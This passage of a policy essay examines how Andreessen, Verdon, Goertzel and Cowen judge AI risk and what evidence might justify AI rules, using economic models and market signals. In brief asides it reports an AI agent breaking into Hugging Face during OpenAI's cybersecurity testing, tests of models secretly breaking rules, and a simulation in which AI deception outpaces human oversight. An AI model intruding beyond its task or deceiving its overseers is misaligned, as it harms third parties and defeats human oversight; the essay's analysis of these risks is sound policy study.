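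Companies could also restrain themselves without asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, told the two companies to do this in September. Sacks wants product liability to discipline the companies and opposes a government approval system. Anthropic's later delays meet his challenge to a small extent, but they were short.

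Support from people with nothing to gain would be the most direct evidence. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a July letter from AI company staff, who risked slowing their own employers. But many of them probably own shares in those employers, and a rule that kept out competitors could make the shares more valuable. Andreessen makes this kind of evidence hard to find, because he says that anyone with a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is "probably a Bootlegger", and most people who study AI risk full time need someone to pay them.

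By that standard, Andreessen isn't neutral either. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), makes money when the AI companies it funds grow, and strict rules could reduce the value of many of them. It backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to figures from The Information cited by TIME. Latent Space's *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser* (April 2026) describes the firm as having just raised $15 billion. As Masnick and Bode point out, Andreessen has also sat for years on the board of Meta, a large, established company.

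Alan Jacobs, a critic who annotated Andreessen's essay, complains that Andreessen questions everyone's motives except his own. Jacobs agrees with Andreessen's conclusion because he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he objects that Andreessen reaches it largely by calling his opponents a cult.

### The manifesto's case against slowing down

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, Andreessen (2023) no longer asks about evidence. He names the precautionary principle as an enemy and calls it "deeply immoral". He says it would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire, and he blames it for holding back nuclear power. He adds, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He regards a death as "a form of murder" if it could have been prevented by an AI that someone blocked.

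The claim about lives is plausible if it means that delaying AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Suppose AI will eventually find cures that save a million people a year, and a treaty delays them all by one year. A million people would die because of the delay. But if the treaty also lowers the chance of an AI disaster that would kill all 8 billion people alive by more than 1 in 8,000, it would save more lives than it loses, on average.

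Someone can therefore accept Andreessen's premise and still support a slowdown. But the calculation also shows why he is right to ask for evidence. Nobody can measure a risk of 1 in 8,000 for an event that has never happened, and if people can assert such a number without evidence, they can justify almost any restriction. Tests of the smaller claims can show whether the estimate should rise or fall, though they won't supply an exact figure.

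Andreessen calls failing to save people with AI a form of murder, which suggests that he doesn't want to weigh the tradeoffs at all. But by the same moral argument, ignoring good warnings and releasing a system that kills people seems at least as bad.

The manifesto states no condition for accepting AI rules. Andreessen praises "testing ideas empirically" and "the actual Scientific Method", which would commit him to taking a well-designed test seriously. But he also writes that people "will always be the masters of technology", and he mentions nothing that could show otherwise. Critics can cite his praise of science as a reason to hold him to the questions in the earlier essay, but he doesn't promise to accept the answers.

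### Why proof might not lead to a treaty

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen accepts one danger, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things. His remedies are to enforce existing laws, since hacking and building bioweapons are already crimes, and to use AI for defence. He adds that "if a new bad use is identified, we ban that use". This is the firmest commitment in the essay, and it covers only the use of AI, not its development.

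Andreessen also says that the greatest risk is China winning global dominance in AI. He takes his strategy from Ronald Reagan's approach to the Soviet Union: "We win, they lose." A test showing that AI is dangerous might persuade him to support new criminal laws or more defensive research, but he would have to abandon this strategy to accept a binding limit on both countries. Reagan's record might make such a limit easier for him to accept, because Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles and let each side inspect the other.

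### Regulating use and testing for danger

The firm has since turned his preference into detailed policy. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, call bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer and doesn't dictate how to make hammers. He would accept new laws that address an "evidence-based risk" and whose benefits exceed their costs, including the cost to competition. This is close to a stated condition for regulation, though he applies it to domestic consumer protection.

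The hammer comparison works for fraud, where a person chooses to misuse a tool, but works badly for agents that choose their own methods. The Hugging Face intrusion happened during OpenAI's own testing, so no customer had misused a model. American hacking law mainly covers people who break in intentionally, and Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent at OpenAI. A rule that applies only once someone uses a finished product would come too late for this kind of accident.

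a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which the firm had published by January 2026, goes further than the hammer argument. It proposes that a technical federal office could test models for national security risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and "the ability to evade human control". Andreessen had dismissed the loss of human control as superstition in 2023. His firm now suggests that the government measure it.

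The roadmap asks lawmakers to focus on *marginal* risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it. Researchers can estimate this without waiting for an attack. In a 2025 trial, Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only ordinary internet resources scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. The groups were small and a written plan is far from a weapon, but this is the kind of evidence Andreessen Horowitz says it wants.

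a16z leaves out the step that would make its proposal a firm condition. The roadmap says that policy should follow "evidence, not headlines", without saying what test result would justify stopping a release. Elsewhere it seems to decide the result in advance, stating that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" in cybersecurity because it helps both attackers and defenders. Help to both sides need not cancel out. An attacker may need one unrepaired flaw, while a hospital has to find and repair all of its own without interrupting care.

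The roadmap's disclosure requirements are also limited. Developers would have to disclose who built a model, its release date, the period its training data covers, its intended uses and formats, its languages, and its licence, but not the results of dangerous-capability tests.

The roadmap is a plan for Congress and proposes no treaty, but one of its arguments also applies to international rules. The roadmap says Congress should lead on regulating model development because AI models cross state lines. They cross national borders just as easily. A federal testing office would also give the United States some of the staff and methods it would need for joint testing with China.

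However, Leading the Future, a political action committee, raised $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI to defeat candidates who favour stricter regulation, according to Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*. This complicates the bootlegger story, since a company that wants strict rules to keep out competitors has little reason to fund opponents of those rules. A company might still prefer one mild federal law to many state laws, and Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes blocking state rules as a main aim of the spending.

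White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto and AI committees together spent $250 million on the November midterms, and that most of the money they spent in competitive races backed losing candidates. Voters may support AI rules well before anyone meets Andreessen's standard of evidence.

Andreessen's tone changed little in the months before the intrusion. In April 2026 he argued that both utopians and doomers expect change to come faster than it will, according to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). In June, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026) presented many common fears about technology as a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity. He now sits on the president's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*. He seems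 to have made no public statement on whether the events of July answer any of the questions he asked in 2023.

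## Guillaume Verdon and e/acc: rules that do not concentrate power

Andreessen asks for proof that AI is dangerous. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, also doubts the danger, but he worries more about who would control AI if governments acted on the supposed danger. He thinks a treaty that put AI in the hands of a few states or companies would itself be a disaster. Laboratory evidence about how models behave would not answer that objection.

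### From thermodynamics to free markets

Verdon opened the Beff Jezos account while working at Google X, a secretive research lab, because he felt unable to think aloud under his own name. In July 2022 he and a co-author known as bayeslord published the notes, which Verdon signed as beff. He says in Manifold's July 2026 interview, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, that he wrote them in his last two weeks of holiday before starting his chip company. Forbes revealed his identity in December 2023, partly by comparing recordings of his voice.

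The notes begin with dissipative adaptation, a theory associated with the physicist Jeremy England. Living things stay organised by taking in usable energy, or free energy, and giving off heat. England's theory describes how matter with an outside energy source, such as sunlight, can settle into arrangements that absorb that energy well. It builds on the Crooks theorem, which compares the chance of a process with the chance of the same process running backwards:

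P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

ΔS is the entropy (roughly, disorder) that the process produces, and k is a physical constant. A process that gives off a lot of heat is therefore very unlikely to run in reverse. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.

They then apply the idea to society. They argue that evolution follows from it, because things that copy themselves use up more energy and intelligence helps them find it. Companies and states, in their view, are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. They also consider capitalism a form of intelligence because it moves resources to organisations that prove useful. They credit this idea to the philosopher Nick Land. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* describes this supposed preference for ever more complex and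 intelligent life, including markets, as the core of e/acc.

The case against central control relies on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when its members vary more in fitness. Suppose half of an economy's capital grows by 20 per cent a year and the other half doesn't grow, so the average growth rate is 10 per cent. After a year the growing half makes up 54.5 per cent of the total, and the average rises to 10.9 per cent. If all the capital had grown at 10 per cent, the average would have stayed there. A regulator who makes every company behave alike removes the differences that selection depends on.

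According to the notes, regulators use simple models of a chaotic system, information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and anyone who corrupts the top controls the rest. Total surveillance wouldn't help, because officials would still have to reduce what they saw to something a person can understand.

The points about hierarchies are much stronger than the physics. The Crooks theorem compares a process with its reverse and doesn't rank every possible future. England's comparison of different outcomes also depends on how easily matter can reach each one. Thermodynamics also doesn't determine how fast a change happens. Graphite is more stable than diamond at room temperature and pressure, but diamond takes far longer than a human lifetime to turn into graphite. So someone could accept all of Verdon's physics and still ask AI companies to take two more years.

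Another limit of Fisher's theorem is that selection can improve only a population that survives. Verdon told Manifold that civilisation resembles the stock market, where people who take calculated risks see their wealth compound. But an investor with a 1 per cent chance each year of losing everything has about a 63 per cent chance of ruin within a century, however good the other years are. Variety is valuable among companies that can fail separately, but much less useful against a risk that everyone shares.

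### The step from "is" to "ought"

The notes urge people to follow the "will of the universe". Even if the physics is right, it only describes what tends to happen, and David Hume pointed out in 1740 that facts alone never establish what people ought to do. A reader commenting below the notes makes the same point by imagining a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil. You would still want her treated, even if the doctor were right about the biology.

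In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, recorded soon after Forbes named him, Verdon compares thermodynamics to gravity, which he says people can disbelieve in but can't opt out of. A contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc* complains that supporters usually answer critics this way, by saying that anyone who fights the universe will lose. That is a prediction, and it doesn't answer the moral question. And if nobody can stop technological growth, a treaty can't either, so e/acc supporters have no reason to fear one.

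Verdon clearly does fear one. A more careful version of his claim is that people who slow down lose to people who don't. Under a worldwide agreement, though, there would be nobody to lose to. His answer is that a stagnant civilisation would still be vulnerable to nature, for instance to an asteroid that it lacked the technology to deflect. This is a fair argument against stopping forever, but asteroids large enough to end civilisation are so rare that they give almost no reason to oppose a delay of a few years.

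His values also differ from those behind most AI rules. He measures progress by the energy a civilisation captures and uses, and regards pleasure and pain as crude signals about survival. The notes express no particular loyalty to biological life. Verdon isn't indifferent to humans, since he hopes they will merge with AI or use it to improve themselves. But evidence that machines would replace us might not be enough to convince him that international rules are justified, as it would be for most people.

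### What he would accept from governments

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon responded to proposals from researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. He agreed that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. He expected independent auditors to appear without a law, because customers would want proof that a product was reliable. He called it arbitrary to require that about a third of AI research budgets go to safety. He didn't address the proposal to require companies to adopt safety measures when they find dangerous capabilities.

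Verdon most opposed an alliance between large AI companies and the government, and he called for "separation of AI and state". He ranks the concentration of AI power among the biggest existential risks and thinks history provides much better evidence for it than for a machine takeover. He is right about the history, since dictators have killed tens of millions of people and AI systems have never tried to take over a country, although any new danger lacks a historical record at first.

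Verdon made the wider case against slowing down in Bankless' *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (2024), which also covers regulation and an "AI Bill of Rights". In December 2024, Reason asked him whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", by analogy with the American right to bear arms. The magazine described his company's goal as artificial general intelligence that "remains beyond the control of a single corporation or government". By 2026 he was applying the analogy to computing power, telling Manifold that not everyone needs a supercomputer in the basement, but that the gap between the public and the authorities should be smaller.

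Verdon made his largest concession in the same interview, when he said he had once wanted pure decentralisation but now thought some balance was important. He argued that because little information reaches the top of a society, the top should exert only a little control, as when the Federal Reserve sets a single interest rate. "Maybe we can have some regulation for AI," he said, though he thought every current proposal had the wrong scope.

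He was less flexible about a pause. Asked whether China should stop if the United States did, he replied that both would secretly carry on because "there's too much upside". He rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, which he said have no use except destruction, and recommended better defensive AI instead. He didn't say whether he would support a pause that inspectors could verify.

Connor Leahy, an AI safety advocate, pressed Verdon harder in a 2024 debate. According to one viewer's notes, *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, Verdon eventually agreed that governments might have to ban some technologies. Mowshowitz writes in *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy* that Verdon briefly admitted that energy and growth were not his only ultimate values, but complains that Verdon kept switching between reasonable claims and much stronger ones.

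These admissions show that Verdon accepts that the case for faster technology can have exceptions, though he has not accepted that AI is one. This matters because critics often describe e/acc as a faith without exceptions. The host of Doom Debates' *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (2025) says e/acc supporters treat an AI catastrophe as an "illegal exception" to their rule that faster technology is always the best bet.

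### Why he names no evidence

Verdon seems never to have said what would persuade him to accept an international rule. He comes closest when he tells Manifold that having no regulation is best "for now", until people work out how the technology functions. He doesn't say how to tell when they understand it well enough. The 2022 notes make the condition harder to meet. They argue that any model of society simple enough for humans to understand is too crude to steer it, an objection that would remain even if researchers could explain every part of a neural network.

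His philosophy also makes it difficult to set a threshold for risk. He refuses to estimate the probability that AI will kill most people because he thinks the world is too chaotic to predict. Yet he asks people who fear this to list the steps leading to it and give each a probability, which nobody could do if he is right about chaos. He is also inconsistent when he says that tyranny is much more likely than a machine takeover, since that is itself a judgment of probability.

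His request is still useful, but the answer may reassure him less than he expects. If each of five steps has a 50 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones happen, the chance of all five is about 3 per cent, which is a higher risk of a crash than most people would accept on a flight.

Verdon also regards the benefits of AI as too large to estimate. An unlimited benefit outweighs any finite harm unless the harm would destroy the benefit too. This suggests a condition that e/acc could state in its own terms. Verdon wants civilisation to last as long as possible, so evidence that racing ahead would shorten its life should count heavily with him, though he hasn't drawn that conclusion.

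Verdon also uses the word "hyperstition" for beliefs that help bring about what they describe. He argues that AI companies preoccupied with cyberattacks and biological weapons are more likely to produce them. The intrusion at Hugging Face, which grew out of a cybersecurity test, gives his argument some support. But a company can't remove a dangerous skill by not looking for it, since a model that is very good at programming will probably be good at finding security flaws. Discouraging such tests would also make it harder to find early evidence of danger.

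### Which rules could pass

Verdon's objections imply that he might tolerate a rule that didn't place control of AI in a few states or firms. Talks and an incident channel easily meet that condition. Shared standards could meet it if small developers and open-source projects could afford to follow them. Joint testing could meet it if two governments published their results so that everyone could learn from them, but a body that can veto releases is the kind of central authority he fears.

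Verdon and his interviewer, the physicist Steve Hsu, argue that controlling AI would require a world government, because otherwise a country such as Singapore could keep building it. But governments phased out most ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol without creating one, and Singapore doesn't make the most advanced AI chips. Verdon and Hsu's argument would be stronger against a ban on something that anyone could build in a basement.

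A binding limit on the computing power used to train a model would be a single number, like the interest rate in Verdon's example, and it could narrow the gap he worries about. If the leading company uses 100 times as much computing power as the best open-source project, a ceiling at ten times the project's level would reduce that ratio to 10. But if the American and Chinese governments exempted their own laboratories, the treaty would create the monopoly he fears. To meet his condition, the ceiling would have to bind the governments enforcing it, and other countries would need to see the inspectors' findings. Even then, he could object that it slowed growth.

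Verdon's own work could make such a limit harder to enforce. He speaks of getting 10,000 times more intelligence per watt from his company's new kind of computer. At that efficiency, the work of a 100-megawatt data centre would need 10 kilowatts, about as much as four electric kettles. Inspectors can find a giant data centre without watching everybody, but they couldn't find a machine that draws so little power that way. If he succeeds, the least intrusive kind of limit may be possible for only a few more years.

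Spreading AI widely also has dangers. A balance of power may restrain governments that fear retaliation, but it does little to prevent accidents or stop people who don't care whether they survive. If 10 million people owned a system that could help start a pandemic, and one in a million tried to start one each year, there would be ten attempts annually. Buterin, who debated Verdon in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, shares his fear of concentrated power but also worries about losing control of AI.

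### Ben Goertzel and "the right hands"

Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who has long favoured decentralised systems, makes a similar objection without relying on Verdon's thermodynamic argument. He published *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) on 14 September, two days after Amodei called for pacing. He concedes more to Amodei's side than Verdon does, agreeing that the risks are real and that developers are not taking enough care. But he objects that sincere worry has become mixed with self-interest and elitism.

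Drawing on evolution and Freud, Goertzel argues that natural selection gave people both selfish and cooperative motives, that civilisation upset the balance between them, and that people now tell themselves flattering stories about why they act. He therefore treats evil as something that happens to people, companies and nations under pressure, and admits that it has happened to him. On this view, safety does not depend on getting advanced AI into "the right hands", because power and rivalry can corrupt whoever holds it.

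This is a good reason to distrust a small committee with control over AI, whoever appoints it. It doesn't show that a slowdown would fail, since people with mixed motives can still be right, and Goertzel applies the same diagnosis to everyone. His theory may also support some kinds of treaty. He writes that people and institutions usually lose their balance because they compete for limited resources, and he includes the rivalry between the United States and China in his diagnosis. An agreement that eased this rivalry without giving control to a new authority would remove some of the pressure he blames.

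## Tyler Cowen: a published model and a market signal

Verdon thinks the world is too chaotic for anyone to put a number on the risk from AI. The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes for the blog *Marginal Revolution*, is nearly as doubtful about prediction. But in 2023 he asked people worried about AI for a mathematical model of how it would end the world, and by 2026 he wanted them to bet on it. Economists often ask each other for both. Either could in principle provide early evidence, because a model or a market price can exist before AI does any damage.

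### Radical uncertainty

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argues that nobody can foresee what a radical new technology will do. Nobody in Gutenberg's time, he points out, knew that the printing press would bring both the scientific revolution and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario for AI is unlikely, including the one where it kills everyone. He also thinks that people who argue about the future for long enough become too pessimistic, because destruction is much easier to describe than a complicated society that keeps working. He concludes that "we should take the plunge".

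The point about pessimism is a good one, and people who spend years writing disaster scenarios should take it seriously. But unlikely scenarios can add up. If there are 100 possible futures, each with a 1 per cent chance, and 20 end in disaster, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent even though each future is improbable.

The blogger Scott Alexander called Cowen's reasoning the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the mistake of concluding that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He imagined astronomers spotting an enormous alien starship on its way to Earth. Being unable to predict what the aliens would do would not reassure anyone.

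Cowen had anticipated something like this. He asks whether you would board a plane if you were radically uncertain that it could land. His answer is that the world is leaving its long period of stability with or without AI, so we can't stay on the ground. But joint testing or a waiting period is more like inspecting the plane before takeoff.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI researcher who had debated Cowen in person, attacked the claim about prediction more directly in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*. He recalled that a year earlier Cowen had been just as dismissive of forecasts that advanced AI might arrive soon, and had been wrong. The people who got that forecast right were often building the systems, and many of them were worried about controlling what they built. Aschenbrenner's own argument doesn't depend on an elaborate scenario. He expected advanced AI to be more powerful than nuclear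 weapons, and he noted that its builders didn't yet have a reliable way to control it.

A good record of predicting how fast AI improves is only modest evidence that someone is right about what it will do. Still, that record counts against the view that nobody can know anything about the subject.

### The demand for a model

Later in 2023, Cowen told the economist Russ Roberts on the podcast *EconTalk* that people who fear AI should produce an "actual mathematical model" of the danger. He contrasted them with people who worry about COVID or climate change, who can point to models that others test against data.

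A simple epidemic model is an example of what he was asking for. Suppose each infected person infects two others over five days. One case leads to 64 new ones in the sixth round of infections, a month later. If people halve their contacts, each case leads to only one more and the epidemic stops growing. Researchers can estimate from early cases how many people each case infects, publish a forecast and find out within weeks whether it was wrong. Critics of the forecast can also see which assumption to dispute.

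A user of the prediction site Manifold opened a market on whether Cowen would publicly acknowledge by 15 October 2023 that someone had developed such a model for AI. He seems not to have done so, in which case the market's terms required it to resolve to "no".

At least one person tried to change that with a small computer simulation. In it, the AI's alignment with human wishes improves at first, then falls quickly once the AI becomes better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing it. The builder sent the simulation to Cowen and reported that they both found it interesting but not real evidence.

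That seems fair, because the timing of the collapse depends on how fast deception and oversight each improve, and in 2023 researchers had barely begun to measure either. They have made some progress since. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Apollo Research tested how often models secretly broke rules. Repeating those tests on each new generation of models would supply one of the numbers the simulation lacked. A simulation of this kind could provide early evidence if its forecasts about oversight proved correct while oversight still worked.

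Another respondent offered $300 for a model of a narrower question, how much an AI system gains from each further effort to improve itself. The answer matters because self-improvement doesn't always lead to explosive growth. A compiler, which turns a programmer's code into something a computer can run, can compile an improved version of itself, but the gains soon fade. Suppose the first round of improvement makes a system 10 per cent faster and each later round gives half the improvement of the one before. The total gain will never exceed about 21 per cent. If every round instead gave 10 per cent, the system would be about 117 times as fast after 50 rounds.

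Much of the disagreement about recursive self-improvement is about which of these patterns AI research follows. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which Lifland used to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposals, addresses the same question in far more detail. People who worry about AI therefore now have quantitative models of how quickly it might improve, but Cowen asked for a model of extinction, which these do not yet provide.

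Some critics reject the request itself, because a threat can be real before there is any trend to extrapolate. Ten million years ago, an observer could have warned that the descendants of certain African apes would one day threaten the giant ground sloths of the Americas. The apes lived on another continent, would have lost a fight with a sloth, and had never killed one, so the warning would have rested on speculation about weapons that nobody had invented. But humans did reach the Americas, and they probably helped to wipe the sloths out.

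The example shows that a danger can be real even when no one can model it. But it is of limited help to a government, because the same observer could have told equally vivid stories about many other animals that never threatened anyone. Cowen's request for a model is best understood as a way to tell good warnings from bad ones. It becomes unreasonable only if he treats the lack of a model as evidence of safety. Like Verdon, he asks for a forecast that his own view of the future seems to rule out.

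### What an economic model of extinction contains

Economists have since published formal models of AI and extinction. The clearest is by Charles Jones of Stanford, who wrote it for a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a large American network of economists. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and that, after about ten years, it will pose a one-time risk of killing everyone. Until then, people can spend part of their income on reducing that risk. Spending more leaves them less to enjoy now but makes them more likely to be alive to enjoy the future.

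The best level of spending balances the two:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on safety and δ is the risk of extinction. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, and average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so V is roughly 180. η measures how effectively spending reduces the risk. A very pessimistic η of 0.01 means that spending 1 per cent more lowers the risk by 0.01 per cent of its current level.

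With a 1 per cent risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018. So even if safety spending hardly works, it would be worth devoting about 1.8 per cent of income to it.

Jones then solves a fuller version in which the effect of spending depends on how much people have already spent. In his baseline, half of the risk is removable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. He counts only people alive today. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

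| Assumption | Best spending per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with a 1% risk of extinction | 15.8% of GDP |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% of GDP |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% of GDP |
| The risk is 0.1% | Nothing |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from ranges he thought plausible. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

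Jones compares these figures with the pandemic to make them less startling. COVID-19 killed about 0.3 per cent of those it threatened, and Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP to limit it. He admits that nobody knows whether that was the right amount.

Jones's mathematical model has assumptions that anyone can inspect, but it doesn't meet Cowen's demand. Jones assumes a risk of extinction and works out what to do about it, whereas Cowen wants a model that shows where the risk comes from. Jones calls 1 per cent a reasonable benchmark and cites a survey in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 or 10 per cent. Anyone who finds those estimates baseless will think the same of the conclusion, which depends on them.

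By Jones's approximation, safety spending becomes worthwhile in the model's baseline once the risk over the decade exceeds about 0.3 per cent. A skeptic who calls extinction "a distant possibility", as Cowen does, could therefore make the disagreement more precise by saying whether that means more or less than 3 in 1,000.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also use a formal model to ask how much existential risk is acceptable in return for faster growth. They conclude that society spends far too little on AI safety, but their scenarios also take future growth rates as given. Models of this type don't always support caution. Jones notes that in his earlier work, fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer.

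None of this is a case for a treaty. Jones's model is about spending on safety, which one country could do alone. He does observe that AI companies impose risks on everyone else, and he asks at the end whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

### Cowen's challenge to buy puts

Cowen's second demand is that people who expect an AI catastrophe invest accordingly, which they can do without a theory of how AI would kill anyone. In *Mistakes in financial economics*, published on Marginal Revolution in August 2026, he recommends put options that are far "out of the money". A put gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. If that price is far below the current one, the put is cheap and usually expires worthless, but it pays very well in a crash. Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts and keeping the rest of one's savings in ordinary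 investments. He thinks few worried people do this, perhaps because deep down they don't expect things to be that bad.

Cowen was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some chance that it kills everyone. Betting against shares would lose money in a boom and be pointless if everyone died. Cowen replied that many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, include a period of visible catastrophe in which put options would pay off before everyone died.

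In September, the political writer Matthew Yglesias gave an answer similar to Chivers's. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026), he writes that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice. They told him to buy shares in the chip company Nvidia, which paid off well, or to get a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in stock. Some recommend call options on the whole market, which pay off if it rises sharply. They believe that AI will transform the economy and might then kill people, and the first belief matters more to an investor. Yglesias writes that, for an investor, the opposite view is that AI is a bubble. He concedes that it is a little embarrassing how much their position looks like ordinary optimism about AI.

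Aschenbrenner said in 2023 that many of the people he knew who were worried about AI had bought Nvidia early. Cowen isn't impressed by such bets because someone who buys shares can be completely wrong about AI and still earn a normal return. He says only a bet that prices will fall reveals what the person believes.

The cost of puts is a better reason to avoid them than expecting the market to rise first, because the owner can buy new puts each year at a higher price level. Suppose a share index stands at $100, and a one-year put, which gives the right to sell at $70, costs 50 cents. If the index falls to $50, the put pays $20, or 40 times its cost. Buying the put every year therefore breaks even on average if such a crash happens in one year out of 40, and makes money if crashes are more frequent.

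Someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of an AI disaster that crashes the market within ten years puts the risk at about 1 per cent a year. Even if ordinary causes add another 1 per cent, this person should expect to lose money on the puts. They might still want them as insurance, just as people buy fire insurance that loses money on average. But they can decline without hypocrisy, and a 10 per cent chance of disaster is enough to make someone want international rules.

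### Whether markets would notice in time

Some of Cowen's critics say there will be no warning, because AI systems will already control the world's infrastructure by the time anyone worries. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), he points out that these critics are already worried. He argues that it would be strange to see the danger coming and also believe that nobody else will notice as cyberattacks and other incidents multiply. He questions why the critics are so sure if the coming evidence won't persuade anyone else.

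This is Cowen's best argument, and it should trouble anyone who claims both that the evidence is overwhelming and that investors will ignore it to the end. It also implies that if disasters build up in public, market prices could respond before the worst one.

But markets might not respond early enough for governments to do much. In 2020 the S&P 500 reached a record high on 19 February, almost four weeks after China had locked down Wuhan, and then lost about a third of its value in less than five weeks. Someone who bought puts in January could have made a large profit, which supports Cowen, but the crash came too late to give governments a useful warning.

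A serious event could also barely move share prices. Suppose the botnet that Amodei fears did $300 billion in direct damage. American shares are worth tens of trillions, so even if the whole loss fell on listed companies, it would be 1 per cent of their value or less. Unless panic made the fall much larger, the puts in the example would expire worthless. Cowen suggests that worried people overlook $100 billion in added cyber costs because it seems too mundane, but costs of that size could also have little effect on the price of a fund that tracks the whole market.

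A large fall in share prices can be just as hard to interpret, because investors will sell the same shares whether they think AI is dangerously strong or too weak to earn back its costs. In an August 2026 article on what could slow AI, Cowen mentions that Situational Awareness, the AI-focused hedge fund Aschenbrenner founded, had lost $35 billion in two weeks in July. The Hugging Face intrusion happened the same month, but Cowen discusses the loss as part of the fear that AI is a bubble.

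### What interest rates can and cannot reveal

Share prices reflect hopes and fears about particular companies, so long-term interest rates might be a clearer signal because they depend on how people value the future as a whole. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued this in an online essay in January 2023, and Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023) introduced them as favourite thinkers. They developed the argument later that year in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

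Consider someone deciding whether to lend a dollar for a year at a real interest rate r, meaning the rate after inflation. The money they get back will be worth less to them than money today for several reasons. They are impatient. They may be dead. And if the economy has grown, they will be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less. In the standard model, they are just willing to lend when

1 = 0.99 × (1 − p) × (1 + r) / (1 + g)²

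where p is the chance of extinction during the year and g is the growth in consumption. The 0.99 for impatience and the power of 2 are the values Jones uses. The power of 2 means that if your consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to you. For small numbers the equation simplifies to

r ≈ 1% + 2g + p

Both faster growth and a higher risk of extinction therefore raise the interest rate, and nobody can tell from the rate alone which of them did it:

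| What investors expect | Growth per year | Chance of extinction per year | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| An AI boom | 5% | 0% | 11% |
| An AI catastrophe | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| Some of each | 3.5% | 3% | 11% |

After ten years of the boom, people would be consuming 63 per cent more than before. A 6 per cent yearly risk would add up to a 46 per cent chance that everyone was dead over the same period. Investors would demand the same 11 per cent real interest rate in either case. Real rates in normal times have usually been lower than the 5 per cent in the first row, so the model is a better guide to the direction of a change in rates than to their exact level.

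A *low* rate is more informative, since it suggests that investors expect neither outcome soon. Chow and his co-authors found that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They thought this meant that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. They considered the first reading reasonable and said that markets were decisively rejecting timelines of ten years or less. This is evidence about when AI will transform the economy, but it can't settle whether AI is dangerous, which someone deciding on a treaty needs to know.

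*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of the standard model, this decline means investors expected less growth or saw less chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. A 2025 Marginal Revolution post with the same title answered the question with "No".

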